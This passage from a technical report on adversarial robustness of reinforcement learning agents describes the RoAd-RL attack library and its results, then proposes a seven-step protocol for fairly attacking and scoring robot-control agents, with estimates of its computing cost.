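*RoAd-RL* is broader but has weaker attacks. It works with Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, and supports DQN, PPO and SAC. It includes three attacks, FGSM, PGD and JSMA (which changes only a few influential coordinates), and seven filters for cleaning up observations. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations over 115,200 episodes, but none included learned attackers or robustly trained agents. Their results show why clean return should be measured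 with the defense on. With one filter that replaces suspicious observations, a DQN agent's positive return in the landing task became a negative return twice as large, and the drop was nearly the same under all three attacks.

### A protocol and its price

The following protocol would avoid most of these problems when comparing a regularized agent with a vanilla one on a single robot task:

1. Give both methods the same number of tuning runs. Fix the settings, then train five new agents with each method.
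2. Measure every agent's clean return with all defenses active, and run random noise, MAD and the critic attack as a first check. If a very large budget doesn't ruin the agent, look for a fault in the attack or an agent that ignores its observations.
3. Train Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against each of the ten agents, with 56 random settings for each attack. If a defense uses noise or a filter, include it when computing gradients.
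4. For each method, take the agent whose lowest return is the median of the five, and attack it with the full grid of 2,328 attackers.
5. Run the ten strongest attackers again on 1,000 new episodes, and use those results for the final score.
6. Repeat the strongest attacks at half and twice the budget. SA-RL and PA-AD need retraining at each budget, while Robust Sarsa can reuse its critics.
7. Publish the clean return, the lowest return and the CVaR at 1% and 5%, with the results for all ten agents and the attacker settings.

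The choice of 56 settings is a compromise, because Andam and colleagues tested random search only for Robust Sarsa and only against one agent.

Andam and colleagues report that running the full grid against one agent on one task took about 1,382 CPU-hours, or roughly 22 hours on a 64-core machine. Training the SA-PPO agent takes 2.2 hours. Their sweep of eight methods on three tasks took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the runs used to select the agents.

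At the same speeds, step 3 would take about 88 CPU-hours per agent, or 880 for all ten. The two full sweeps would add 2,764, for a total of about 3,650 CPU-hours per task, or 57 hours on the same machine, not counting tuning the agents and testing other budgets. Running the full grid against all ten agents would instead take 13,820 CPU-hours.
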